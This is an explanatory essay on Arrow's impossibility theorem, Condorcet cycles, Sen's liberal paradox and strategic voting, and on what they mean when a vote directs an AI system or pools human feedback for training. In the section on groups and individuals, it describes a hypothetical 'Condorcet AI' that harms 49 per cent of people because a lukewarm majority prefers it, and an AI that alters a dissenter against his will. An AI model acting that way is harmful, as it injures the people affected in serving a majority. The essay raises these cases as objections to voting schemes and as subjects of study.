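# Arrow's theorem, Condorcet cycles and voting rules as the principal of an AI system

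## How majorities can cycle, and what Arrow proved

Arrow's impossibility theorem is a result in social choice theory, the study of how groups turn their members' preferences into collective decisions. The economist Kenneth Arrow published it in 1951. It concerns procedures that combine each person's ranking of some options into one ranking for the whole group. Arrow listed five conditions that one might reasonably ask of such a procedure and proved that, with three or more options, no procedure meets all five. The puzzle behind the theorem dates to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, showed that majority preferences can form a cycle, in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A.

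Both results are about committees and electorates, but they bear on AI because developers have begun to let groups of people direct AI systems, sometimes by vote. If a system should do what a group wants, and a vote determines what that is, then a cycle in the vote leaves the system without an obvious instruction. People disagree about how serious this problem is, and the disagreement depends heavily on exactly what Condorcet and Arrow showed.

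### What it means for a vote to direct an AI

A principal is the person, group or procedure whose instructions or preferences an AI system should serve. The principal is easy to identify when one person gives the orders. It is harder with a group, because the members rarely all want the same thing and "do what they want" doesn't tell the system what to do. A voting rule, meaning any fixed method that turns the members' ballots into a group decision or ranking, can supply an instruction. A vote is an AI's principal when the system treats the rule's result as its instructions, rather than serving a particular member or working out for itself what would be best for them all.

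Few real systems fully fit this definition. The closest is a small one called Botto, an AI artist that generates and sells images. According to Botto's documentation, people who stake (lock up) its crypto token receive voting points, which they spend on the images they prefer. They also vote on updates to the software that makes the art. The project describes votes on formal proposals as binding. Fortune (2025) reported that the image votes train the algorithm to suit its audience's tastes. It also reported that any visitor to the website can vote, which does not match the documentation.

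The large laboratories have used votes more cautiously. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), over 1,000 people in 19 countries saw prompts on which reasonable people might differ and ranked four possible replies to each. Researchers compared the rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Staff then adopted some of the resulting proposals, deferred others and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. The public's rankings were advice, and OpenAI remained the principal. The company also focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later research, so the exercise mostly avoided the disagreements that can produce cycles. In March 2026 OpenAI wrote that it was still investing in this kind of public feedback.

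An earlier exercise went further in one respect. In 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to consult about 1,000 American adults. They could vote on proposed rules for a chatbot or add their own, according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes how the research team turned the results into a "constitution", a written list of principles, and trained a language model to follow it. Anthropic thought this might be one of the first times the public had "collectively directed the behavior of a language model". The constitution that now governs Claude has a different origin. More than a dozen outsiders reviewed it, but a panellist quoted in the Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) noted that Anthropic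 openly does not present it as coming from the governed.

Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, suggested a more binding arrangement. One hundred randomly selected citizens would choose three model constitutions, and the US government would make adopting one of them a condition of federal contracts. Any such scheme needs a rule for turning 100 people's opinions into a choice of three documents.

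### A committee that goes round in circles

Suppose a committee of three directs an AI system that manages a software product. A new version is nearly ready, and the system can release, delay or cancel it. The committee has told the system to follow the vote. The members rank the options as follows.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | release | delay | cancel |
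| 2 | delay | cancel | release |
| 3 | cancel | release | delay |

A list like this, with one ranking for each member, is called a profile. We can compare the options two at a time. Members 1 and 3 prefer release to delay, so release wins by 2 to 1. Members 1 and 2 prefer delay to cancel, so delay wins by 2 to 1. Members 2 and 3 prefer cancel to release, so cancel beats release by 2 to 1, even though release beats delay and delay beats cancel.

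Majorities therefore prefer release to delay, delay to cancel, and cancel to release, which is a Condorcet cycle. Every majority margin (the number of directors who prefer the first option minus the number who prefer the second) is one vote. No option is a Condorcet winner, meaning one that beats every other option in a two-way majority vote. Whichever option the AI chooses, two of its three directors prefer the same alternative.

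Each member's preferences are transitive, so a member who prefers release to delay and delay to cancel also prefers release to cancel. The majority's preferences are not transitive because a different pair of members makes up the majority in each comparison.

Majorities can also cycle when there are more than three voters and their rankings are not perfectly symmetric. Suppose seven people vote. Three rank delay, cancel, release; two rank release, cancel, delay; one ranks cancel, release, delay; and one ranks release, delay, cancel. Release beats delay, delay beats cancel, and cancel beats release, each by 4 to 3.

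### Arrow's five conditions

A natural response is to look for a better voting rule than a series of two-way majority votes. Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda and several later writers did this by studying how particular rules behaved. Arrow instead began with properties that a rule ought to have and asked which rules have them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains.

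One of these properties, unrestricted domain, requires the rule to work for every possible profile. Arrow's reason was that people choose a rule before they know what the voters will want. Whoever builds a voting rule into an AI system also does so before seeing the ballots. If ties are allowed, three options have 13 possible rankings, so a rule for three members must handle 13³, or 2,197, profiles.

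Arrow also required the rule to always produce a group ranking, which is a complete and transitive ordering of the options that may contain ties but not cycles. Weak Pareto, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, requires that if every member strictly prefers one option to another, the group does too. Non-dictatorship excludes any rule under which one member's strict preferences prevail on every profile, however many others disagree.

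The remaining condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, takes more explaining. It requires that the group's comparison of two options depend only on how the members rank those two. Suppose the committee's members change their minds about delay and now hold these rankings:

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | delay | release | cancel |
| 2 | cancel | release | delay |
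| 3 | delay | cancel | release |

Member 1 still prefers release to cancel, and members 2 and 3 still prefer cancel to release, so independence requires the group's ranking of that pair to stay the same. Majority voting passes because cancel beats release by 2 to 1 in both profiles. The Borda count, which gives each option points for its position in every ranking, fails because the members' opinions about delay change how the group ranks release against cancel. With two points for a first place and one for a second, release and cancel tie at three points each in the original profile, but cancel leads release by three points to two in the new one.

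The formal versions need a little notation. Let X be the set of options and number the members 1 to n. Write x Rᵢ y when member i likes x at least as much as y, and x Pᵢ y when member i strictly prefers x. A voting rule f takes a profile (R₁, …, Rₙ) and returns a relation R on X, the group's preference, whose strict part is P. The five conditions are then:

- Unrestricted domain: f returns a result for every list of n complete and transitive orderings of X.
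- Group ranking: for every profile in the domain of f, the relation R is complete and transitive.
- Weak Pareto: for every profile and all x and y in X, if x Pᵢ y for every member i, then x P y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no member d such that, for every profile and all x and y in X, x P_d y implies x P y.
- Independence: for all x and y in X and any two profiles, if each member ranks x against y the same way in both, then f ranks x against y the same way in both.

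Arrow's theorem states that if X contains at least three options and there are at least two members, no rule f satisfies all five.

Pairwise majority voting meets every one of Arrow's conditions except transitivity, as Livson and Prokopenko (2025) point out in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*. It accepts any profile, respects unanimity, has no dictator once there are three voters, and compares only two options at a time. The committee's cycle proves that it breaks the group-ranking condition. Some authors, including Livson, Pritam and Prokopenko (2026) in *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox*, treat the same failure as a breach of unrestricted domain instead. If a voting rule must by definition return a ranking, majority voting has no valid result for the committee's profile.

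### Why no rule can meet all five

D'Antoni (2024), in *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow*, proves the theorem by starting from Condorcet's cycle and showing how to build a similar one for every rule without a dictator. Most other proofs assume that a rule meets the other conditions and then show that it has a dictator. D'Antoni's proof assumes that members' rankings contain no ties. Readers can follow it using the committee's three options and no algebra.

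Put three questions to each member, arranged so that they form a circle. The original profile gives these answers:

| | Release over delay? | Delay over cancel? | Cancel over release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | no |
| Member 2 | no | yes | yes |
| Member 3 | yes | no | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

Three yeses make a cycle, and three noes make the same cycle in reverse, so someone with a consistent ranking can never give either set of answers. The other six patterns match the six possible strict rankings. A table of answers therefore represents a profile of rankings whenever every member's row contains at least one yes and at least one no. The group's row must also contain both to be a ranking, and under majority voting it sometimes doesn't. The proof must show that every other rule without a dictator also fails on some table.

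The first step relies on independence, which means that the group's answer in each column depends only on the members' answers in that column.

Weak Pareto does the second. Pick any set of members, S, and suppose that they answer yes to the first question while everyone else answers no. Let the second column be the exact reverse, with S answering no and everyone else yes. Every row now has a yes and a no in it, so the third column can contain anything. If everyone answers yes there, the group must answer yes, and if everyone answers no, the group must answer no. The group's answers in the first two columns are the same in both cases, because nothing in those columns has changed. If they were both yes, the unanimous yes in the third column would complete a cycle. If they were both no, the unanimous no would complete the reverse one. So one must be yes and the other no. (A tie cannot occur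 either. If the group were indifferent between release and delay, its answer on delay against cancel would have to flip whenever its answer on cancel against release did, and the second column has stayed fixed.)

The same reasoning applies to any two of the three columns, so a rule that never cycles has two properties. First, if a set of members gets its way on one question when only they say yes, it gets its way on all three. Such a set is called "winning". Second, for any set of members, either that set or the set of everyone else is winning, but not both.

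Some winning set M has no smaller winning set inside it, because the full membership is a winning set by weak Pareto and the number of members is finite.

Suppose M has two or more members, so that it can be split into two nonempty parts, A and B. In the first column, let everyone in M say yes and everyone else say no. In the second, let only the members of A say no, and in the third, only the members of B. Each person says no exactly once, so this is a genuine profile. M is winning, so the group answers yes in the first column. A is smaller than M, so A is not winning, and the people outside A therefore form a winning group. They all say yes in the second column, so the group does too. The same argument applied to B gives yes in the third column, which completes a cycle.

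The committee's table is the smallest case of this construction. Under majority voting, any two members form a winning set, but no single member does. If M is members 1 and 3, A is member 3, and B is member 1, the answers match those above.

Suppose instead that M is a single person, d. If some winning set leaves d out, let d alone say yes in the first column, that set in the second, and everyone in the third. Again each row contains a yes and a no, and the group says yes three times. A rule that never cycles must therefore have d in every winning set. Every set containing d must also be winning, because otherwise the people outside it would be a winning set without d. The group's answer is therefore always d's, which makes d a dictator.

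This completes the proof for three options. The proof for longer lists is essentially the same. D'Antoni considers profiles in which the members disagree about three options and rank all the others identically. Livson and Prokopenko extend the argument to members whose rankings contain ties.

For a committee of three with strict rankings, D'Antoni also goes through every candidate rule by hand. There are 216 profiles and six rankings that a rule could assign to each, which makes 6²¹⁶ possible rules. Independence, weak Pareto and the two facts above cut these to eight. Three are dictatorships, three contradict one chosen member whenever the vote is not unanimous, and the last two are majority rule and a "minority rule" that sides with whoever is outvoted. The committee's own profile eliminates both majority and minority rule, since the majority answers yes to all three questions and the minority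 answers no. Other profiles eliminate the three rules that contradict a member, leaving only the dictatorships.

With more than three options, a cycle sometimes involves only lower-ranked options and leaves a clear favourite on top. But Livson and Prokopenko also proved that any rule meeting the other four conditions produces, for some profile, a cycle through every option, so no option can count as the group's first choice.

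### What the theorem does not claim

Arrow's theorem proves that, across all possible profiles, every rule without a dictator that meets the other conditions produces a cycle on at least one. It does not prove that most profiles produce cycles, or that the profile in front of a given AI system does, so it is weaker than the claim that no voting rule works. In the committee's second profile, the one used to illustrate independence, majorities prefer delay to both release and cancel, and cancel to release, so majority voting produces a consistent group ranking. Majority voting cycles on 12 of the 216 strict profiles open to the committee. How often real groups have such profiles is an empirical question, because real preferences are not spread evenly over the possibilities.

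The theorem also leaves groups free to make decisions. Even on the cyclic profile, the committee could draw lots, let one member decide, or vote on two options and then put the winner against the third (in which case the order of the votes determines the outcome). Each of these methods produces an instruction that an AI could carry out. But the committee cannot have a rule, fixed in advance, that meets all five conditions whatever its members prefer. A group that gives up one condition can often keep the other four. Majority voting, for example, meets all but the guarantee of a ranking, and the Borda count meets all but independence. With only two options, majority voting meets all five.

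A cycle is not in itself a contradiction, since the committee's three majority results can all be true together. Livson and colleagues compare it with rock-paper-scissors, where rock beats scissors, scissors beat paper and paper beats rock, and nobody thinks the rules incoherent. The results become contradictory only if we also assume that a group's preferences must be transitive, as one person's supposedly are. Arrow built that assumption into his definition of a social welfare function, his name for a rule of this kind, and at first defended it on the ground that collective choice should "reflect rational choice-making".

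## The objection that a vote gives an AI no coherent principal

If a group can want something only if its preferences are transitive, a Condorcet cycle leaves the group's AI system with nothing definite to pursue. The full objection has six premises, and only the fourth comes from Arrow's theorem.

1. Serving a principal means promoting what it prefers, which is possible only if the principal ranks the options consistently.
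2. A group has no preferences beyond those that a voting rule derives from its members' rankings.
3. A fair rule must accept every profile, respect unanimity, have no dictator, and compare two options only by how members rank those two.
4. With three or more options, every such rule fails to return a consistent ranking on some profiles.
5. The groups that direct AI systems will sometimes have such profiles.
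6. On such a profile, the system either has no group preference to serve or serves one that comes from the choice of rule and not from the members.

It follows that a group cannot count on a vote to give its AI a coherent principal.

The first premise is common in AI research. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists four theses about alignment and finds that most approaches assume at least two. One of the four is that a system with several principals should maximise the satisfaction of "their aggregate preferences". *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) likewise describes an agent's goals as an ordering of outcomes. If a group has no such ordering, an instruction to promote the group's ordering has no content.

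### Riker's two claims

The second premise comes from a dispute about democracy. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), the American political scientist William Riker argued that "the will of the people" means nothing apart from the method of counting votes. He defined populism as the ideal that policy should be what the people want "as a corporate entity" (quoted in Econlib's *What Is Populism?*). A plan to let a vote direct an AI is populist in this sense. Riker thought populism failed "merely because it is empty", not because it was wrong (quoted at the start of Ingham (2013), *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*).

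One of Riker's two claims was that group choice is ambiguous, because reasonable rules can choose different winners from the same ballots. He imagined an observer, Zeus, who knows every voter's true tastes but cannot predict the group's choice without knowing the voting method. *Empirical social choice* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2014) retells one of Riker's real examples, in which scientists ranked possible trajectories for a spacecraft. Two counting methods picked one set of trajectories and two picked another. Plurality voting, which counts only first choices, would have picked a third.

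Ambiguity does not require a cycle. Suppose that nine people direct the software system from the earlier example, and rank its three options like this:

| Number of members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | release | delay | cancel |
| 3 | cancel | delay | release |
| 2 | delay | cancel | release |

Release wins under plurality voting, with four first-place votes. In a runoff, delay is eliminated because it has the fewest first-place votes, and cancel then beats release 5 to 4. Delay wins under two-way majority votes, beating release 5 to 4 and cancel 6 to 3. The majority's preferences are transitive, but the AI would still get a different instruction under each of these three familiar rules.

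Riker also claimed that majority rule is unstable. When majorities cycle, some majority prefers another option to whichever one the group picks, and Riker believed that this happened often. Ingham points out that people use "cycle" for both a pattern in a group's preferences and a process in which the group moves from one policy to the next and back again. The pattern doesn't imply the process, so if an AI released the product based on the committee's cyclic preferences, the committee might never reopen the question. The objection needs only the pattern, because it concerns whether the members wanted the release, not whether they will reverse it.

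Riker called voting results "arbitrary". In *Can Populism Be Defended?*, Dowding (2006) takes this to mean that the results cannot reflect the true structure of the voters' preferences, not that they are random. A populist might therefore adopt one rule in advance and treat its winner as the group's will. Riker replied that voters can misreport their preferences and whoever controls the agenda can steer the result, so nobody can tell whether honest voting would have produced the same winner.

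In his rebuttal, *Democracy Defended*, the political theorist Gerry Mackie argues that such problems are neither frequent nor harmful enough to discredit democracy. He also accuses Riker of wrongly inferring that people can never rule out manipulation from the fact that they sometimes cannot. Dowding agrees that Riker sometimes reasons this way but thinks Riker's main claim survives. It would be a similar mistake, in the case of AI, to conclude from the six premises that a vote will always fail to reflect what a group wants, since they support only the conclusion that it sometimes will.

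Riker still thought elections were useful because they let voters remove bad rulers, whatever else the results may mean. The equivalent for an AI would be a vote on whether to keep or withdraw the system. Such a vote cannot cycle because it has only two options, but it would not determine what the system should do while it was running.

### Arrow and Sen applied to human feedback

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied the argument to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's outputs and developers train the model towards the ones people prefer. He treated each person who gives feedback as a voter with a complete and transitive ranking. Combining their feedback into one training signal then requires a voting rule, to which Arrow's theorem applies. Mishra concluded that there is "no unique voting rule" for training a model while treating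 everyone equally.

Mishra used his example only to show that rules can disagree, but it has both of Riker's problems. Thirty per cent of people rank three outputs in the order 1, 2, 3; 45 per cent rank them 2, 3, 1; and 25 per cent rank them 3, 1, 2. Output 2 wins under plurality voting, but if output 3 drops out, output 1 beats output 2 by 55 to 45. (Mishra's text swaps the names of the two rules.) The majorities also form a cycle: 55 per cent prefer output 1 to 2, 75 per cent prefer 2 to 3, and 70 per cent prefer 3 to 1.

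Mishra's conclusion does not follow from Arrow's theorem. The Borda count and majority voting both give every person the same weight, and each breaks only one of Arrow's conditions. No rule is unique in treating people equally because many rules do, which is Riker's ambiguity problem. That problem is enough to justify Mishra's recommendation that developers disclose their voting rule in the model card, a document that describes a model and its testing.

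Mishra also drew on the economist Amartya Sen's 1970 theorem, often called the liberal paradox. Sen started from the idea that some choices, such as the colour of a person's walls, are that person's own business. He considered two requirements for a rule: that at least two people each have the final say over some pair of options, and that the rule never choose an option when everyone prefers a particular alternative. He proved that no rule can guarantee both for every combination of preferences.

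In Sen's example, two people called Prude and Lewd have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

- Prude has the final say between reading the book himself and nobody reading it, so the rule cannot choose "Prude reads it".
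- Lewd has the final say between reading the book himself and nobody reading it, so the rule cannot choose "nobody reads it".
- Both of them prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so the rule cannot choose "Lewd reads it".

No option is left.

Mishra adapted the story to three outputs about a political party: that it is fascist, that it is not, and a neutral answer. But he changed the second person's ranking, which removed the paradox, so his example does not illustrate Sen's theorem, though the theorem is sound. His first person prefers the neutral answer, then "fascist", then "not fascist". The second prefers "not fascist", then the neutral answer, then "fascist". Individual rights rule out "fascist" and the neutral answer, but "not fascist" remains, and there is no other output that both people prefer to it.

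Mishra then inferred that any model trained on human feedback "will be misaligned with every user in some dimension". Sen's theorem is weaker than that, since it shows only that a conflict arises on some preference profiles, and those profiles must include people who care about each other's private choices. If Prude and Lewd each cared only about their own reading, Lewd could read the book, Prude could leave it alone, and neither would object.

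His remedy was to build separate models for narrower groups of users with shared values. Making the group smaller does not help by itself, because Arrow's theorem applies even to a group of two. Shared values might help, since like-minded people are less likely to produce a troublesome profile. The theorem still applies to each group, so the remedy works only if the fifth premise is wrong and such profiles do not turn up. Someone must also decide who belongs in which group.

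### When no option comes first

A developer might reply that an AI does not need a complete ranking, only one option to carry out. But no option comes first when a cycle runs through all of them, and Livson and Prokopenko show how to construct such a profile for any rule that keeps Arrow's other conditions. They take the patterns of answers that make three options cycle and copy them across all the remaining pairs. Applied to the committee of three, with a limited trial as a fourth option, their method gives this profile:

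| Member | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | release | delay | trial | cancel |
| 2 | delay | trial | cancel | release |
| 3 | cancel | release | trial | delay |

Majorities prefer release to delay, delay to trial, trial to cancel, and cancel to release, each by 2 to 1. The objection would therefore still hold if its first premise were much weaker and required only that the principal have a favourite.

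Livson and Prokopenko count a chain of comparisons as a cycle even if only one is a strict preference and the rest are ties, so the group may be less divided than the word "cycle" implies. They also slightly overstate their case when they say that a full cycle leaves no overall ranking information. In the table, release and delay each win two of their three comparisons, while trial and cancel each win one. An AI could use that difference to narrow the choice, but it would then be following a rule that breaks the independence condition.

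Ingham reaches a related result about governments, without requiring them to rank anything. A government that responds to its citizens' preferences even when no Condorcet winner exists must do at least one of three things: treat citizens unequally, sometimes choose a policy when everyone prefers another, or sometimes abandon a policy for a rival after a shift in opinion that made the first more popular than the second. Ingham thinks this is a worse problem for representative government than for direct democracy, in which citizens decide policy themselves. An AI that acts for a group is in much the same position as the government.

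### Groups and individuals as different kinds of thing

Even without cycles, a vote might be a bad principal. Cederborg (2025), in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, describes a hypothetical powerful "Condorcet AI", which works out what billions of people would want on reflection and always picks the Condorcet winner if there is one. Suppose that 51 per cent of people agree about everything and think it would be mildly nice if the AI hurt the other 49 per cent as much as possible. That outcome beats every alternative by 51 to 49, so the AI must bring it about even though the majority hardly cares.

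This principal is coherent, because one bloc outvotes everyone else on every question and the group's ranking is therefore as consistent as the bloc's own. Cederborg's complaint is that serving the group harms its members, and preventing cycles would not answer it. He accepts that the same voting criterion is much safer in ordinary politics, where persecuting half the population could start a civil war and a lukewarm majority would not think that risk worth taking. His case depends on an AI strong enough to remove the risk. A vote on which images an AI artist should sell carries no comparable danger.

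The example reflects a more general argument that a group whose members disagree, including about how to settle their disagreements, doesn't want anything as a group until someone picks a voting rule. People tend to imagine that the group already wants something and that the rule measures it well or badly. That picture is roughly right for a single person, because if an AI misreads what Steve wants, Steve exists independently of the AI's model of him and can object. But different voting rules create groups that want entirely different things, such as whatever any narrow majority prefers or whatever the people with the most extreme preferences want. This is the second premise again, and Cederborg adds that nobody should expect a group defined in this way to be good for its members. He compares it with a man named Gregg, who might want to upload his mind to a computer and let his cells die.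 An AI that helped him would serve Gregg correctly but leave every one of his cells worse off.

Cederborg wants each person to have real influence over any preferences that an AI adopts about that person, and he argues that no AI serving a group can offer this. In his test case, everyone except Dave wants the AI to alter Dave so that he no longer enjoys cracking his knuckles. An AI that does what the group wants will alter him, so it cannot also give him a say over himself. The case resembles Sen's, but Dave's right conflicts with the wishes of a near-unanimous majority, whereas the right in Sen's case conflicts with a preference that everyone shares. The incompatibility is partly due to Cederborg's definition, which does not count an AI as doing what the group wants if it follows votes only within the limits of individual rights. Someone designing a voting scheme could accept his argument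 and add those limits.

The claim that a group has no preference until someone picks a voting rule also has an exception. If every member prefers one option to another, every rule that respects unanimity ranks the first above the second.

### What Arrow leaves of social alignment

Korinek and Balwit build on that exception. They distinguish direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it pursues society's goals and takes account of everyone it affects. Ideal social alignment would require a complete social ranking, which they accept that Arrow's theorem rules out in general. But society may agree that A is better than both B and C while remaining split between B and C. They define a system as socially aligned if its choices fit the comparisons on which people agree.

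They see rights as a common way to record such agreement and cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the European Union's data protection law. They also expect larger groups to agree on less, so a system that serves humanity would have fewer instructions than one that serves a club.

This gives an AI some guidance in many cases, but none in the committee's case. Its three members do not all agree on how to rank any two options, so the AI could release, delay or cancel without contradicting a shared preference. Korinek and Balwit acknowledge that where society is truly divided, its preferences do not determine what the system should do. Sometimes people may agree to let operators decide for themselves. Otherwise they need institutions to settle the matter, which leaves the problem with whoever designs the voting rule.

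To cover more cases, Korinek and Balwit suggest lowering the standard from universal to near-universal agreement. That can bring the cycles back. Ingham notes that when there are at least as many options as people, even majorities of all but one person can form a cycle. Suppose ten people rank ten options in the same circular order, each starting from a different option. Each option then beats the next by 9 to 1, and the last beats the first by the same margin. A high threshold is safer with fewer options. With three, majorities of more than two-thirds can never form a cycle, because each person's ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle.

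### Where the replies disagree

Each of the four main replies rejects a different premise. Critics who find Arrow's conditions too demanding deny the third premise, that a fair rule must meet them all. Others deny the fifth, that the groups directing AI systems will have the troublesome profiles, because they think real disagreement is limited. Those who propose counting strength of preference deny the second, because their rule would use more information than the members' rankings. Supporters of lotteries deny the sixth, because a suitable lottery can settle a cycle without arbitrarily favouring any member or option.

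## The reply that Arrow's conditions ask too much

A group can escape Arrow's theorem by giving up one of his five conditions. Few critics want to allow dictators or ignore unanimous preferences, and dropping unrestricted domain makes sense only if troublesome combinations of preferences are rare among real voters. That leaves the independence condition and the requirement of a group ranking.

### Doing without a group ranking

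According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist James Buchanan argued in 1954 that Arrow had wrongly applied a property of individual choice to groups. Circular preferences seem confused in a person, but Buchanan saw no reason to expect a committee's majority votes to be as consistent as one person's preferences. He even thought cycles could be useful, because shifting majorities stop any single majority from getting its way permanently. If he was right, the objection's first premise, that a principal must rank its options consistently, is the wrong standard for groups.

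Arrow changed his defence in the second edition of his book, arguing that transitivity matters because it makes a group's choice independent of the order in which the group compares the options. The economist Charles Plott later showed that this independence doesn't require a full group ranking. It is enough for the group's strict preferences to be transitive, even if its ties are not.

Sen proved in 1969 that a rule can meet this weaker requirement along with all of Arrow's other conditions. Under his rule, the group prefers one option to another only if at least one member does and no member prefers the reverse. Otherwise the two options tie. Suppose two people direct the software system from the earlier example. One ranks release, delay, cancel, and the other ranks cancel, release, delay. Both prefer release to delay, so the group does too. They disagree about how cancel compares with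 the other two options, so it ties with both. These ties are not transitive, since release and delay both tie with cancel but not with each other. Still, the group's strict preferences cannot form a cycle, and the AI can release or cancel without going against any of them.

But the philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that every rule of this kind creates an oligarchy. If all the oligarchy's members strictly prefer one option to another, so does the group, and if even one of them strictly prefers the second option, the group cannot strictly prefer the first. An oligarchy of one is a dictatorship. If the oligarchy is smaller than the group, some members have a veto that others lack. If it includes everyone, as under Sen's rule, one dissenter among 1,000 members turns a near-unanimous preference into a tie. For the three-member committee, Sen's rule would produce a three-way tie, which gives the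 AI no more guidance than Korinek and Balwit's standard of social alignment does.

### Choosing a winner without ranking the rest

An AI often needs only one option to carry out, so a group might use a voting rule that picks a winner without ranking the other options. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) notes that a theorem similar to Arrow's also applies to such rules.

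Such rules can also encourage dishonest voting. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, covers rules that pick a single winner without using chance, accept every profile, and allow at least three options to win. Any such rule is either a dictatorship or sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting their preferences.

The Encyclopedia gives an example using the Borda count with four options, worth four, three, two and one points. Voter 1 ranks them A, B, C, D, and voters 2 and 3 both rank them B, A, C, D. B wins by 11 points to A's 10. If voter 1 moves B to the bottom of their ranking, B drops to 9 points and A wins, so voter 1 gets their favourite by misreporting their preferences. When someone raised this problem with Borda, he reportedly replied that his scheme was meant for honest people.

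People who give feedback to AI developers can do the same thing. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three evaluators who rate a reply from 0 to 10. Two of them give it a 6, and the third thinks it deserves a 3. If the developer uses the average, the third evaluator can report a 0 and pull the result down from 5 to 4, closer to the rating they want. (The median would stay at 6 either way.)

This gives some support to Riker's claim that nobody can be sure what lies behind a voting result, since an AI might act on ballots that misrepresent what its directors want. But the theorem shows only that voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences, not that they often can or that they can tell when they would. Voters who know little about one another's preferences find it harder to manipulate the result. Conitzer and colleagues warn against relying on that ignorance, which they compare to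 trying to keep a computer secure by hiding how it works.

### Whether other options are irrelevant

Conitzer and colleagues conclude from the research that followed Arrow that, in general, a ranking-based rule can avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes only by weakening the independence condition. The reply therefore depends mainly on whether a fair rule must meet that condition.

Arrow's own arguments for independence are not very convincing. He said that if a candidate dies after people have voted, the choice among the survivors should not depend on how people ranked the dead candidate. But as the Encyclopedia points out, nobody's preferences need change when a candidate dies. The death shortens the list of options, whereas independence is about different rankings of the same list. Arrow also argued that nobody can observe people's preferences about unavailable options. That may be so,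 but it is no reason to ignore their preferences about the available ones.

Mackie makes a similar point about the 2000 American presidential election between George W. Bush, Al Gore and Ralph Nader. It seems right that a comparison of Gore with Bush should not depend on what voters thought of Abraham Lincoln. But independence also requires the comparison to ignore what they thought of Nader, who was on the ballot. Mackie accuses Arrow's defenders of confusing two meanings of "irrelevant": not available, and not one of the two options being compared.

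Independence also excludes some information about fairness. In an example from the economist Marc Fleurbaey, Ann has ten apples and two oranges, and Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. If neither prefers the other's fruit, the allocation is free of envy, which is a reason to favour it over one that isn't. We can tell whether they envy each other only by asking how they compare this allocation with one in which they swap baskets. Independence bars a rule from using that answer when it ranks the original allocation against a third.

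The best argument for independence is that it limits manipulation. In the Borda example, voter 1 changed the result between A and B by lying about how B compared with C and D. A rule that ignored C and D when comparing A with B would have prevented this. The political scientist Iain McLean concluded that without independence "you have gross manipulability". This is a reason to prefer rules that are hard to manipulate, but it doesn't show that a fair rule must satisfy independence. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that voters can sometimes gain by lying under any non-dictatorial rule that picks a winner from three or more options, so keeping independence would not eliminate the problem.

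Instead of abandoning the condition, we could weaken it. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining people's preferences, describes a version that lets the comparison of two options depend on how each voter ranks them and how many other options the voter places between them. The Borda count satisfies this version, which still allows voter 1's trick because moving B to the bottom puts two options between A and B where there were none before.

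### Condorcet's 60 voters

Condorcet gave an example with 60 voters that shows what a group gains and loses by dropping independence.

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | A | B | C |
| 17 | B | C | A |
| 2 | B | A | C |
| 10 | C | A | B |
| 8 | C | B | A |

A beats B by 33 to 27, B beats C by 42 to 18, and C beats A by 35 to 25, so the majorities form a cycle. The Borda count, with two points for a first place and one for a second, gives B 69 points, A 58 and C 53, so the group ranking is B, A, C.

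Another approach is to discard the weakest majority in the cycle. The majority margins are 6 for A over B, 24 for B over C, and 10 for C over A. Without the first of these, B comes ahead of C and C ahead of A, so B wins again. Three modern rules develop this idea in different ways:

- Ranked pairs goes through the majority results from the largest margin to the smallest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. Here it accepts B over C, then C over A, and rejects A over B.
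- The Schulze rule looks at chains of majority wins and counts each chain as only as strong as its smallest margin. B reaches A through C with a strength of 10, while A reaches B directly with a strength of 6, so B ranks above A.
- Split Cycle finds every cycle, discards the smallest margin in each, and elects whatever option is then undefeated.

All three elect B here. With four or more options they can disagree, and Split Cycle may leave several options undefeated.

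Plurality voting elects A, which has 23 first places to B's 19 and C's 18. Instant runoff also elects A. C drops out because it has the fewest first places, and A then beats B 33 to 27.

If C withdraws, A beats B by 33 to 27. Under the Borda count and the three rules that discard the weakest majority, the withdrawal of a losing option therefore changes the winner from B to A. Plurality and instant runoff have the same problem when B withdraws. A wins under them with or without C, but without B, C beats A by 35 to 25.

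No rule can avoid sensitivity to losing options in a three-way cycle. Whichever option wins, some majority prefers another option to it. If the third option withdraws, that majority gets its way in any fair two-way vote. The sensitivity comes from the cycle, so it is no reason to prefer one of these rules to another. There is still some case for B, because the majority that prefers another option is smaller for B (33 voters) than for A (35) or C (42).

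### Reward models as voting rules

Developers who train a model on pooled human feedback have already given up independence, whether or not they think of the process as a vote. They usually train a reward model on people's comparisons so that it can score each output, then train the main model to produce outputs that score highly. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) show which voting rule this method amounts to in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

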